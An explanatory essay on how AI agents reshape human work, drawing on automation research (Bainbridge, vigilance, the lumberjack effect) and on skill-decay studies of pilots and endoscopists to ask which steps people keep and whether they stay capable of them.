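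Agents have since done much larger jobs. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Jarred Sumner describes how Claude, supervised by one engineer, translated about 535,000 lines of code from one programming language to another in 11 days. This task was very hard by the first meaning of "easy", but it was much easier to specify and check because the new program was supposed to do what the old one did.

Agents have also started to make the judgments of "taste" that Anthropic's engineers were keeping for themselves in 2025. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well Claude Opus 5.5 chose experiments for eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task by any of 24 human experts.

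Models did much worse in *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), where they had to choose the better of two AI safety proposals. Over 92 pairs, the best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for humans. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November, newer models scored near chance or below it. A plausible explanation for models doing worse here is that experiments eventually produce results, while the proposals were judged by expert opinion. Human agreement was imperfect too, so a low score does not prove that the models always preferred the worse idea.

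Margondai and colleagues list other areas where people keep an advantage, including reliability over long periods, unfamiliar problems and physical work. Their most useful example for dividing up work is calibration, or knowing how likely one's own answer is to be wrong. In 2024 research they cite, language models usually stated 80% to 100% confidence regardless of accuracy. An engineer cannot rely on that kind of stated confidence to decide which of an agent's results to check. However, most of their evidence predates the newest agents, and they acknowledge that several human advantages shrank or disappeared while they were writing.

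The most detailed evidence about a workplace in late 2026 again comes from Anthropic. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon et al., 2026) reports that by August agents were working six hours for every hour worked by employees. *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that agents spent 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions waiting for a person. How long a session took therefore depended mainly on the steps left to people, however few they were.

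People had also taken on new steps. "Meta-work", which includes managing agents and building tools to see what they are doing, rose from 10% to 22% of employees' interactive Claude sessions. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) treats this as another case of automation changing people's work rather than just reducing it. It also points out that the study does not discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. If it doesn't, an agent that waits an hour for an engineer's approval may cost the company very little.

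Some people move to new work instead of keeping the steps that AI leaves over. One Anthropic team used to write short pieces of text for the company's website, including the greetings on Claude.ai. After AI took over the writing in the spring of 2026, the team moved to writing prompts and tests for Claude. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) is based on 66 interviews with people at 58 companies that use Claude. They said that the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles around it. These companies are Anthropic's customers, so they may be unusually willing to reorganise, but their experience shows that a company can redesign a job instead of leaving someone with what remains of the old one.

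### Why a step stays with a person

There are at least five reasons why a person might still be doing a step, and a better model directly removes only the first.

| Reason | Example at the payments company | What would let the agent take the step |
|---|---|---|
| The agent cannot do it | Recover from an unfamiliar kind of failure | A better model |
| Nobody can check the result | Decide how much risk of another double charge to accept | An agreed way to judge the decision |
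| The law or the organisation requires a person | Approve the release | A change in the rule |
| The agent lacks access | Ask the shop what should have happened | A connection to the shop's messages |
| People prefer to keep it | Design a part of the billing system that an engineer enjoys working on | A change of mind, or an order from a manager |

A step can stay with people for more than one of these reasons. Even if the agent learned to handle unfamiliar failures, the company might not let it send the refunds that are part of the recovery.

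The second reason covers two problems, which Margondai and colleagues separate because people call both of them "judgment". One is choosing a goal, which no test can settle. The other is recognising a good result. For example, a security engineer at Anthropic described a proposal from Claude that was "really smart in the dangerous way", with a flaw that only an experienced person would have recognised. People need that experience to keep checking agents' work, but they may lose it as they hand steps to agents.

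Rules can require a person to do a step whether or not the person does it well. Margondai and colleagues cite Green's 2022 survey of 41 government policies requiring human oversight of algorithms. The survey concluded that people largely could not provide the oversight these policies required. Fink has since applied that criticism to Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which deals with human oversight.

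The review also covers Vaccaro and colleagues' analysis of 106 experiments. When the AI was better than the person, the two together did worse than the AI alone. Most of those experiments used much simpler systems than today's agents, so the result may not apply to them. Even if it does, the payments company might still keep its approval step, because it also wants someone to be accountable for the release.

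An agent's access can change very quickly, even if the model doesn't improve. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that even nontechnical staff at Anthropic have agents that monitor their email and calendars. If the payments company connected its agent to the support inbox, the agent could itself ask the shop about the second order. The engineer would then lose the only step that involved talking to a customer, even though nobody had decided that agents were better at it.

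The best evidence on what workers want agents to do comes from *Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford survey of 1,500 American workers conducted between January and May 2025. Workers rated how much they wanted AI agents to do particular tasks from their own jobs, covering 844 tasks in 104 occupations, and 52 AI experts judged whether agents could do them. Workers leaned towards automation for 46.1% of the tasks, most often because it would free their time for more valuable work. On a scale from one to five for how much workers wanted automation, only about 7% of tasks averaged four or more, and about 6% averaged two or less.

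The work agents did at the time did not closely match these wishes. The ten occupations whose workers most wanted automation accounted for only 1.26% of Claude.ai use in an earlier sample. Shao and colleagues also identified a "Red Light" zone of tasks that agents could do but workers did not want to give up. Workers' preferences keep these tasks with people only as long as employers agree.

Better models can also weaken preferences, so they don't necessarily remove only the first reason. Of the workers who expressed worries or negative feelings about AI, 45% mentioned a lack of trust in its accuracy or reliability, which could fade as agents improve. Another 23% feared losing their jobs, which a better agent would do little to ease. One of Anthropic's engineers compared using Claude Code to using Google Maps, at first only on unfamiliar routes and eventually for the daily commute. Improvements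 in the model made this wider use possible, but the engineer still had to decide to rely on it, and a company would have to make a similar decision before dropping an approval rule.

Usage data can't show how large each group is, because transcripts don't include tasks that people never bring to Claude, whether the model would fail at them, a manager has forbidden using Claude for them, or someone likes doing them by hand.

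## How can removing the easy steps make the remaining ones harder?

A step left to a person, for whatever reason, may become harder once an agent has taken the steps around it. Bainbridge argued that automation can make the difficult parts of an operator's task harder by "taking away the easy parts". In the payments example, an engineer who has spent three hours reproducing the double billing and tracing its cause can approve the release in a minute. If an agent did that work, the engineer has far more to find out before approving the release.

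Removing the easy steps can make the remaining ones harder even for an engineer whose skills are fresh, so this problem is different from skill decay. It could also plausibly make them easier, since an engineer with fewer steps has more time and attention for each.

### Working storage

Bainbridge used "working storage" for the knowledge of the current situation that an operator carries from one decision to the next. Besides raw readings, it includes the results of predictions and decisions that the operator has already made from those readings and remembers because they will be useful later. An operator might know, for example, that a tank will be full in ten minutes and that the valve above it has been sticking all morning. Later researchers have mostly discussed the loss of this knowledge as a loss of situation awareness.

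Working storage takes time to build. Bainbridge noted that operators who controlled a plant by hand might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator responding to a sudden alarm can either act quickly on very little information or take time to check and think first.

How much this loss matters depends on how fast the failure unfolds. If a failure takes only a few seconds and comes without warning, working storage is no help, and Bainbridge wanted a reliable automatic response instead. An engineer who has a week to work out why a monthly report is wrong can rebuild the missing knowledge. The loss does the most damage between these extremes, when only someone who already understands the situation can act in time. For example, when a payments service starts charging cards twice, every minute the engineer spends reading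 logs means more refunds.

An agent can summarize what it found, which should help the engineer catch up faster. Bainbridge, though, cited research suggesting that people remember information better the more they have thought about its meaning, and she wondered how much operators would learn from a display so clear that they hardly had to think. An engineer is surely better off with a clear summary than with ten thousand lines of logs, but reading it does not provide the half-formed suspicions that come from doing the search, such as the memory of a setting that looked odd but turned out to be irrelevant this time.

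### Information that used to come free

Working storage includes information that nobody set out to collect. Bainbridge observed that operators who control a plant by hand notice abnormal behaviour in the variables they watch to control it, though they may be poor at noticing changes in others. Similarly, an engineer who reproduces a payments fault sees how long each payment takes and which warnings appear in the logs. The eleven steps in the payments example do not include "find out whether the service is getting slower", because an engineer working by hand would probably find out anyway. Once an agent reproduces the fault, the engineer has to look for this information deliberately, and may not know there is anything to look for.

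A person's workload therefore may not fall in proportion to the number of steps removed. In one study that Bainbridge cites, computer assistance made performance worse because the operator still made the decisions and had the added work of checking the computer.

Johnson's report for NASA estimates how workload changes under four ways of dividing the work between pilot and automation, using a simulated pilot that flies a Boeing 747 towards Los Angeles. In the most automated division, instructions from air traffic control go straight into the flight computer. In the least automated, the pilot receives them and sets the autopilot's heading, altitude and speed. The simulated pilot averaged 543 actions per flight in the most automated division and 773 in the least automated, a difference that was not statistically significant. It took the most actions, 902, in a mixed division where it managed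 the descent and the automation managed the route, so that it had both settings to enter and automation to monitor.

In the two most automated divisions, most of the pilot's actions were monitoring. The modellers chose what the pilot would monitor and how often, so this result depends heavily on their assumptions. But real pilots have reported something similar. Johnson cites a survey by Earl Wiener in which more than half of the pilots of highly automated aircraft agreed that automation had not reduced their total workload.

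### More hard decisions in a day

Even if each decision stays as hard as before, a person may have to make many more of them. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an engineer working by hand spends 240 minutes on a payments fault, including 40 on the four steps the company reserves for people: asking the shop what should have happened, accepting the risk, approving the release and recovering if it fails. The engineer can handle two faults in an eight-hour day.

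Now an agent takes the other seven steps. The engineer still spends 40 minutes on the four human steps, plus 20 minutes finding out what the agent did and what state the service is in. Each fault takes an hour of the engineer's time, so the engineer can handle up to eight a day.

| | Faults | Minutes on the four human steps | Minutes rebuilding context | Minutes on the other seven steps | Minutes free |
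|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 2 | 80 | 0 | 400 | 0 |
| With an agent, same number of faults | 2 | 80 | 40 | 0 | 360 |
| With an agent, full day | 8 | 320 | 160 | 0 | 0 |

In the bottom row, the company fixes four times as many faults. The engineer accepts a risk eight times a day instead of twice, and the four human steps take up two thirds of the day instead of a sixth. The hours of routine work that used to separate these decisions are gone, and the engineer spends the time between decisions reading about the next fault.

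The middle row shows that the agent alone does not cause this. If the number of faults stayed at two, the engineer would have six free hours and could use some of them to think harder about each decision. The pressure comes from filling those hours. Kitchen Soap gives one reason to expect companies to fill them. People who work only with other people can go at their own rate, but when they work with computers, the automated part sets the pace and they have to keep up. At Anthropic, where agents spent most of each session waiting for a person, it would be easy to see the person as the thing to speed up.

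The calculation assumes that the engineer never has to wait for the agent and that rebuilding context always takes 20 minutes. An engineer who switches between several agents may have to rebuild the context for the same fault more than once. If that took 60 minutes in total, each fault would take 100 minutes and the engineer would handle fewer than five a day. The company would still be better off, but the engineer would spend more time rebuilding context than on the four steps.

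### Watching a reliable machine

The company could ask the engineer to watch the agent work, which would leave less context to rebuild, but people are bad at watching machines that rarely go wrong. Bainbridge cited N. H. Mackworth's experiments on vigilance (sustained attention to rare events) and concluded that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. She therefore called it "humanly impossible" for operators to monitor for unlikely abnormalities, and wanted automatic alarms to do it.

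Someone has to notice if the alarm system itself stops working. One traditional solution was to make operators keep a log, which forced them to look at the instruments. But people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

Automation can also hide the evidence a person is supposed to watch for. Bainbridge pointed out that an automatic controller may keep compensating for a developing fault, so that no trend is visible until the process is beyond control. For example, an agent that watches live payments might restart a stalled process every few minutes, and the engineer would see a healthy service until restarting no longer worked and they had to take over a failing one. Bainbridge thought an operator who takes over should be more skilled and less busy than usual, because something is probably already wrong with the process.

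Many agents ask for permission before they act, which gives the person something to do. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a 2026 position paper by Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, describes the result as "approval fatigue", in which users stop paying close attention to what they are approving. Unlike in Mackworth's problem, approval requests may arrive constantly, but in both cases the event that matters is rare. An engineer who has approved 200 harmless commands has little reason to expect that the next one will delete a database.

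### What happens when the automation fails

In 1995 Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested how well people take over from a machine. Participants did a navigation task with an expert system, a program that gives advice using rules from human experts, until it failed. They were slower to make decisions after the failure, and the delay was associated with low situation awareness. Participants who had kept more control over the decisions lost less awareness. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause of this loss was the change from actively working through the problem to passively taking in information.

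*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) combined 18 studies that varied the degree of automation, or how much of the task the machine did. Each study also measured how people performed when the machine unexpectedly failed, their situation awareness beforehand, or both. With more automation, people performed better and had a lighter workload as long as everything worked, but they had poorer situation awareness and did worse when the automation failed. The researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because the higher a tree is, the harder it falls.

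In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (DOA is degree of automation), Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues give the example of a system that helps surgeons know where they are inside a patient's body. Surgeons with a more automated version should be faster and more accurate than those with a less automated one while the system works, but worse off if it fails.

The main critics of this research are Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who study and design control rooms. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, they object that only four of the 18 studies included participants who were not students. They found no consistent pattern across those four studies and a nuclear plant experiment of their own. With more automation, routine performance was worse in one study, better in another, and not clearly different in the other three.

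This is a good reason not to assume that the lumberjack effect applies to experts. But it is weak evidence that experts are immune, because only one of the five studies reported how people performed when they took over after a failure. That study, of air traffic controllers, found no effect.

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the effect in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear plant's control room. Eight crews of expert operators followed test procedures by hand and with three degrees of automation. During the tests, a valve would fail to close. With more automation, crews handled the failure no worse and scored higher on the study's measure of situation awareness. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that their results did not support the lumberjack model.

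Wickens and colleagues replied that the lumberjack effect is about what happens when the automation itself fails, whereas here a valve broke and the computer that guided the operators through the procedures kept working. They also objected that the awareness measure tested whether operators knew which readings were important, rather than what the readings were at that moment. Eight crews might have been too few to reveal a difference. The operators' ratings of how far automation had left them out of the loop did follow the pattern that the lumberjack effect predicts.

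The objection about the valve is the strongest, and it is useful for thinking about AI agents. Suppose a new release breaks the payments service while the agent is still working well. The agent can search the logs and suggest a remedy, so more automation may help the engineer restore the service faster, as the plant crews' results would suggest. But if the agent misdiagnosed the original fault and based both its fix and its tests on that mistake, the engineer has to work out that the agent's account is wrong, with little independent knowledge to check it against. The lumberjack effect is a warning about this second case, though Wickens and colleagues accept that nobody has settled how far it applies to complex work in real settings.

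### Developers who supervise agents

Software developers now do a good deal of this kind of supervision. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025, 12 of them from the researchers' own company, Microsoft. The developers rarely watched their agents work, so they avoided most of the vigilance problem. Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest that this was because the developers gave agents small tasks, which finished quickly enough for them to look only at the result.

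This made the code harder for the developers to review. One wanted to make a tiny change, such as a different font size, and spent "quite a bit of time" understanding the agent's code. Another compared the work to reading someone else's handwriting. When developers asked the agent to fix a problem, they felt they had to review everything again because the agent might have made changes elsewhere. The payments illustration allows 20 minutes for rebuilding context, which may therefore be too little for a fault that takes several attempts to fix.

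One developer did not accept this loss of understanding and still read and approved every line of serious work, because colleagues in meetings would rely on them to know exactly how the code behaved. Others took shortcuts, such as treating passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. *Hedwig* (2026), which proposes a way to adjust how closely people oversee coding agents, includes a survey of 21 experienced users, 12 of whom worried about losing their own understanding of the code.

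*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), the larger and more recent study, surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026. Of these users, 83% reported that agents had reduced their workload. Yet 63% rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely mentally demanding, and half reported both a lighter workload and this level of demand. The activities most often rated this demanding were making sense of code that was not their own (59%), keeping track of changes across files, sessions or agents (58%), and coping with doubt about whether the result was right and complete (57%). Someone who had done the work by hand would already know much of this.

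The workload figure may overstate the relief. Wu and colleagues cite an earlier study in which experienced developers believed AI tools had made them faster, when they had actually taken 19% longer. Those tools were much weaker than the agents of late 2026, so the relief is probably real for many people now. Still, timing the work would be a more reliable measure than asking people whether they feel they have less to do.

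Respondents also seemed to be running short of attention. Some 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code agents produced. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of that code, 61% often approved at least one kind of agent action, such as running a privileged command or reading a file that contains passwords, without looking closely. The figure for less careful reviewers was 67%, not significantly different. Developers who gave their agents more autonomy also tended to approve more actions without close review.

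Developers may approve actions without close review because of approval fatigue, or because they have learned that most requests of a certain kind are harmless. The second explanation is less reassuring because developers of systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm did this more often than other developers, for six of the seven kinds of action in the survey. However, the survey relies on self-reported habits and does not show whether any of these approvals led to harm.

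### The case for relief

Defenders of automation can reasonably argue that removing the easy steps lets a person concentrate on the hard ones. Bainbridge reviewed several experiments on this question. In one, people controlled a single variable better by hand, but in a busy cockpit simulator they did better with an autopilot. She inferred that computer help is most useful when the workload is high.

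In another experiment in her review, by Johannsen and Rouse, pilots reported planning less deeply with the autopilot on when conditions outside the aircraft were abnormal, presumably because the autopilot was dealing with those conditions. When the emergency was in the aircraft itself, they reported planning more, and the researchers suggested that the autopilot had freed them to think about other things. So the autopilot helped when it took over work that was separate from the pilots' problem, but they thought less about the problem when the autopilot was handling it.

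Hancock (2013), in *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance*, found a similar mixture. Twelve pilots in a simulator had to follow a flight path, respond to abnormal lights and gauges, and find and shoot targets on the ground. Only the targeting was ever automated. Under full automation, the computer found and identified the target, then fired. Under partial automation, it left the firing to the pilot.

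Pilots followed the flight path most accurately with full automation, less accurately with partial automation and least accurately by hand, as the defenders would predict. But pilots reacted to the lights and gauges faster with partial automation, in 3.28 seconds on average, than with full automation, in 3.81 seconds. Neither time differed significantly from the time by hand. Keeping the last step may have made the pilots more alert but their flying less accurate.

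Each trial lasted four to six minutes, far too short to test the half-hour limit on attention. The pilots also knew that Hancock would ask them how many targets the automation had hit correctly, so they had an unusually good reason to watch it.

In *O-Ring Automation*, the economists Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb make a more general case that automation can relieve workers. An O-ring model, named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, multiplies the quality of all the steps in a job, so one bad step can ruin the whole product. In Gans and Goldfarb's version, a worker divides a fixed amount of time among the steps. When a machine takes some of them, the worker can spend longer on each of the others and do them better.

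Suppose that a job has four steps and a worker does each with a quality of 0.8, where 1 is perfect. The quality of the whole job is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.41. A machine then takes over two of the steps and also does them at 0.8. If the worker uses the extra time to raise the other two to 0.9, the quality of the whole job increases to about 0.52.

The same multiplication can also lower the quality of the whole. If the two automated steps used to supply knowledge that the worker needed, the quality of the remaining steps might fall to 0.7 despite the extra time, and the whole would fall to about 0.31. The O-ring argument about the time a person gains for the remaining steps is therefore compatible with Bainbridge's argument about the knowledge a person loses. Which effect matters more will vary from job to job.

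### When relief should win

Handing steps to the agent should help overall when those steps teach the person little about the ones that remain, as with running tests. Having the agent search for a fault's cause saves the engineer much more time, but the knowledge the engineer loses may outweigh the time saved.

It also depends on whether the engineer keeps the time the agent saves. With an agent and two faults a day, the payments engineer could spend up to 220 minutes on the human steps of each fault, after 20 minutes of catching up. With eight faults a day, the engineer has the same 40 minutes for those steps as before the agent, and knows less about each fault. The gain in Gans and Goldfarb's model comes from spending longer on each remaining step, so the engineer gets it only if the company doesn't fill all the saved time with more work.

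The time that automation frees up helps only if the person keeps paying attention to the job. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving*, a 2014 review, found that drivers who did something unrelated to driving while using either kind of automation had worse situation awareness than people driving manually. Research on drivers' mental workload is less settled. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) reports that some earlier studies found an unsuitable level of workload with partial automation, while others found about the same level as in manual driving.

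Overloaded people have the most to gain from automation, but they may not accept its help. Bainbridge quotes H. W. Sinaiko's observation that people left most of the responsibility to the computer when loads were light and overrode it much more often when loads were heavy. An engineer who behaved this way would rely on the agent during a quiet afternoon, when there was time to investigate by hand, and override it during a night with five failures.

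The effect also depends on how much time the person has before they must act. In the payments example, the engineer can usually read the agent's comparison and ask some questions before accepting the risk of a fix. A failed release usually needs immediate recovery, and the agent may have caused the failure by mistake. The same agent could easily make the engineer better at deciding whether to accept a risk but worse at recovering the service.

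## Do people keep a skill they seldom use?

When a payments service fails, an agent can tell the on-call engineer what it changed and when, but the engineer still needs the skill to recover the service. That skill may have faded if the engineer last used it a year ago. Bainbridge expected people to lose skills they seldom use, which is a separate problem from newcomers never acquiring them.

Bainbridge argued that operators who don't practice a physical skill lose the finer points of how much to adjust and when. In her account, an experienced process operator moves a plant to a new setting with as few actions as possible, so its output changes quickly and smoothly. Under an inexperienced operator, the output swings above and below the target. A former expert who has spent years watching an automated plant may therefore control it like a beginner, and will also find it hard to tell whether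 a swing in the output comes from a fault in the plant or from a clumsy adjustment.

For mental skills, she argued that people retrieve knowledge efficiently only if they use it often. Her example was any school subject that the reader passed an exam in and has not thought about since. Similarly, an engineer who once knew which parts of the payments service to restart first may be unable to remember under pressure. Calling a supervisor helps only if the supervisor has kept in practice.

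Bainbridge gave little direct evidence for either claim. The studies she cited on manual control compared experienced operators with inexperienced ones, so they show how much difference the skill makes but not how quickly people lose it.

### Forgetting after training

Researchers usually measure skill decay by training people, testing them, leaving them without practice for a while and then testing them again. *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) combined 178 such results and expressed each change in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's scores are spread. If scores follow a bell curve, a loss of one standard deviation would drop an average trainee to a level that about 84% of trainees exceeded at the end of training.

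| Time without practice | Number of results | Average change, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 day | 3 | About 0 |
| 1 to 7 days | 89 | −1.01 |
| 8 to 14 days | 13 | −1.52 |
| 15 to 28 days | 19 | −0.93 |
| 29 to 90 days | 33 | −0.65 |
| 91 to 180 days | 7 | −1.39 |
| 181 to 365 days | 11 | −1.03 |
| More than 365 days | 3 | −1.27 |

These losses are large, but they do not grow steadily as the gap lengthens. People who went one to three months without practice lost less, on average, than people who went less than a week. The rows come from different people doing different tasks, so the table does not show how any one group declined. Half the results come from gaps of a week or less. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, a separate meta-analysis of 111 results, found a smaller average loss of 0.38 standard deviations and no clear linear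 relationship with the length of the gap.

Arthur and colleagues also found a larger average loss on cognitive tasks, such as solving problems and making decisions, than on physical ones (1.15 versus 0.75 standard deviations). Accuracy fell by 1.00 standard deviations and speed by 0.32. Some of the difference between cognitive and physical tasks may come from the scoring, because researchers scored accuracy in 87% of the cognitive results and 72% of the physical ones. Even so, the comparison is bad news for people who work with agents, because most of the steps left to them are cognitive and depend on getting the answer right.

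A larger and more recent meta-analysis, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), used 1,344 results from 457 reports and treated time as a continuous variable. Without practice, people lost half of their training gains in accuracy after about 6.5 months and half of their gains in speed after about 13 months.

This meta-analysis covers only skills that involve movement. Tatel (2023), in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*, explains a similar restriction with the example of a novice chef, who may memorize a difficult recipe but still be unable to cook it well in a hurry. Restoring a payments service involves typing, but typing isn't the hard part, so the 6.5 months is only a rough guide to how long an engineer would stay good at it.

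Most participants had only just learned the skill, which is a bigger problem for applying any of these figures to an experienced engineer. Of the results that Arthur and colleagues analysed, 88% came from laboratories, and some studies ended training as soon as a person had done the task once without a mistake. Arthur and colleagues found that practice beyond that point, known as overlearning, protected only weakly against forgetting, although earlier reviewers had thought it was the best protection. But only 30 of the results included information about overlearning, and the amounts varied little. An engineer who has recovered a service a hundred times could well forget more slowly than these averages suggest.

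In most of these experiments, the task stays the same between the two tests, but a payments service changes with every release. Even engineers who remember perfectly how they recovered it last year may be remembering an outdated system. Arthur and colleagues found a much larger loss when the conditions of the second test differed from those of training (2.07 standard deviations, compared with 0.94), though they had only four results of this kind.

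### Airline pilots without their automation

Airline pilots are a better test of what happens to experts. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) put 16 working Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator and took away different parts of the automation. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 hours of flying, most of it in highly automated aircraft.

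The pilots' hand-flying held up well. Only two of the 16 said they ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director (a display that shows which way to steer) turned off. Yet when they flew an arrival without either, they went off course on only one of 48 assigned courses. They missed seven of 48 assigned speeds by more than 10 knots, compared with four of 48 when the autopilot was flying, a difference that was not statistically significant. Casner and colleagues describe these skills as rusty but largely intact.

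The pilots did much worse at the thinking that goes with hand-flying. In a 747, a flight management computer normally tracks the aircraft's position and steers it along a route the pilots have entered. Casner and colleagues asked the pilots to navigate with older radio beacons instead, which none of them practised. All but one could still tune a beacon, and all but one could fly to it. But seven of the 16 misjudged the point at which they had to abandon the landing, six then failed to fly the published heading, and three descended below the minimum altitude. All but one pilot made at least one of the recorded navigation errors. The pilots generally remembered how to work the equipment, but they lost track of where they were and what to do next.

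Casner and colleagues also secretly switched off the system that would have warned the pilots of instrument faults, then created three. When one altimeter began to lag, all 16 pilots noticed a problem, but five did not check it against the other altimeters, and 12 strayed more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude. When every airspeed reading became false, 15 of the 16 set off the stall warning by flying too slowly, and half set it off at least four times. Pilots who said they sometimes practised dealing with puzzling instruments in their airline's training did no better.

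This is fairly strong evidence that these pilots could not do the thinking reliably, but weaker evidence that they had once been able to. The pilots had not taken the same test earlier in their careers, so Casner and colleagues had to infer the loss from the training the pilots remembered. The comparison between flying and thinking is also a little unfair, because 11 of the pilots at least sometimes flew with the autopilot off and the flight director on. A 1971 study by Mengelkoch and colleagues provides some of the missing before-and-after evidence. They trained people to fly on instruments and tested them again after four months without flying. The trainees kept most of their hand-eye skill, but their cognitive skills, including memory for procedures, had deteriorated significantly.

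Bainbridge was therefore right about mental skills, but the evidence from pilots suggests she was too pessimistic about physical ones, at least when people have learned them thoroughly. The difference matters for AI agents because office work involves little physical skill. An engineer's job resembles a pilot's, if at all, in keeping track of a changing situation and working out why the instruments disagree.

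The more often a pilot's mind was on something other than the flight, the more navigation errors the pilot made (a correlation of 0.56). An experimenter measured this by asking pilots, about every two minutes, what they were thinking about. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots keep these skills partly by following what the automation is doing, and lose them if they don't. A correlation among 16 people cannot rule out that some pilots were less attentive in both situations. If Casner and colleagues are right, though, an engineer who reads an agent's reasoning closely might keep more skill than one who only checks that the tests pass.

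### Endoscopists before and after AI

The best-known evidence on skill decay from AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for growths in the bowel through a camera. AI can now mark possible growths on the screen while the doctor works. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 endoscopists at four Polish centres who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The centres introduced AI in late 2021 and switched it on or off depending on the date.

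Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before AI was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. Endoscopists found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients before (226 of 795) and 22.4% after (145 of 648). The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

If AI caused this fall, many patients with adenomas would go undiagnosed whenever it was off. But Budzyń and colleagues did not assign endoscopists at random to work with or without AI for three months, so other changes at the centres could explain the result. For example, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on January 1, 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the analysis rose from 795 to 1,382, including those done with AI.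 The later patients may have been less likely to have adenomas, and the reason for the examination was not recorded in 37% of cases. The endoscopists may also have been rushing, but there were no data on how long they spent looking.

The results with AI switched on make the fall harder to interpret. Endoscopists using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, compared with 28.4% before they had it. Randomized trials had led people to expect a rise of about eight percentage points. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials exaggerated the benefit of AI because using it had already made the doctors in the comparison groups worse. A change in the patients would also explain why, once endoscopists had AI, they found adenomas in fewer than 28.4% of patients both with and without it.

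Lack of practice is an especially weak explanation, because the endoscopists still did 648 colonoscopies without AI in the three months of the later period, not many fewer than the 795 in the earlier one. If AI did make them worse, it probably changed how they searched rather than what they could see. Budzyń and colleagues propose that people who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it, and they cite a small experiment in which endoscopists moved their eyes less when they used AI. Such a change would still be a problem for patients, but a doctor might correct a bad habit much faster than relearn a lost skill.

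In a letter with the same title as the study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) prefer to call the change "skill reallocation". They argue that doctors may practise spotting growths less because they put that effort into other parts of the examination, such as making sure they see the whole lining of the bowel. This is plausible, but the Polish study did not measure whether those other parts improved. In a published reply to this and other letters, Budzyń and two colleagues called their own work hypothesis-generating and asked for trials.

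A Norwegian trial has since tested this more directly. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed the same 13 endoscopists before they had AI, while they used it and after they lost it. The six experienced endoscopists found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of colonoscopies before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after its removal. The differences were not statistically significant. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study.

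The trial is better evidence than the Polish study because each endoscopist used AI for a whole phase instead of switching between days with and without it. But it doesn't rule out a real loss, because the 95% confidence interval for the experienced group runs from 24% lower odds of detection after AI to 12% higher. At the lower end, the detection rate would fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large a drop as in the Polish study. AI also made no clear difference to these endoscopists while they had it, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose any skill.

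*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed one Japanese hospital for three years and found no decline in adenoma detection when doctors worked without AI. Doctors who had been good at finding adenomas before AI arrived seemed to improve. But the hospital had AI in only half of its rooms, so these doctors kept practising without it. Okumura's group answered critics of the study in *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), writing that research on this question varied too much in method to allow definite conclusions.

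*Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez's (2026) review of AI in medical diagnosis, calls the Polish result a "signal", meaning a finding from a single study or from a design that leaves other explanations open. This is fair, and the Norwegian and Japanese results weaken the signal. All three studies also concern a visual skill that doctors kept using or returned to within months, so they provide very little evidence about an engineer who leaves nearly all fault-finding to an agent for two years.

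### Programmers and other professionals

Evidence about other experienced professionals often consists of what they or their colleagues believe about their skills. Tatel describes research in which military doctors returning from deployment lacked confidence in procedures they had seldom done while away. In another study, trainee surgeons returning from research posts felt that their technical skills had slipped, and the senior doctors who supervised them agreed. People can form such beliefs without a test of the skill, and a doctor who has lost confidence may still perform well.

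Tests of performance can show a steep decline, although usually in people with less experience. Tatel cites a study in which only 5% of medical students passed a test of first aid and basic life support two years after qualifying in it. Tatel also reports a correlation of 0.60 between how often practising physicians used a skill and how proficient they were at it. This fits the idea that use preserves skill, but physicians may also take on more of the procedures they are already good at.

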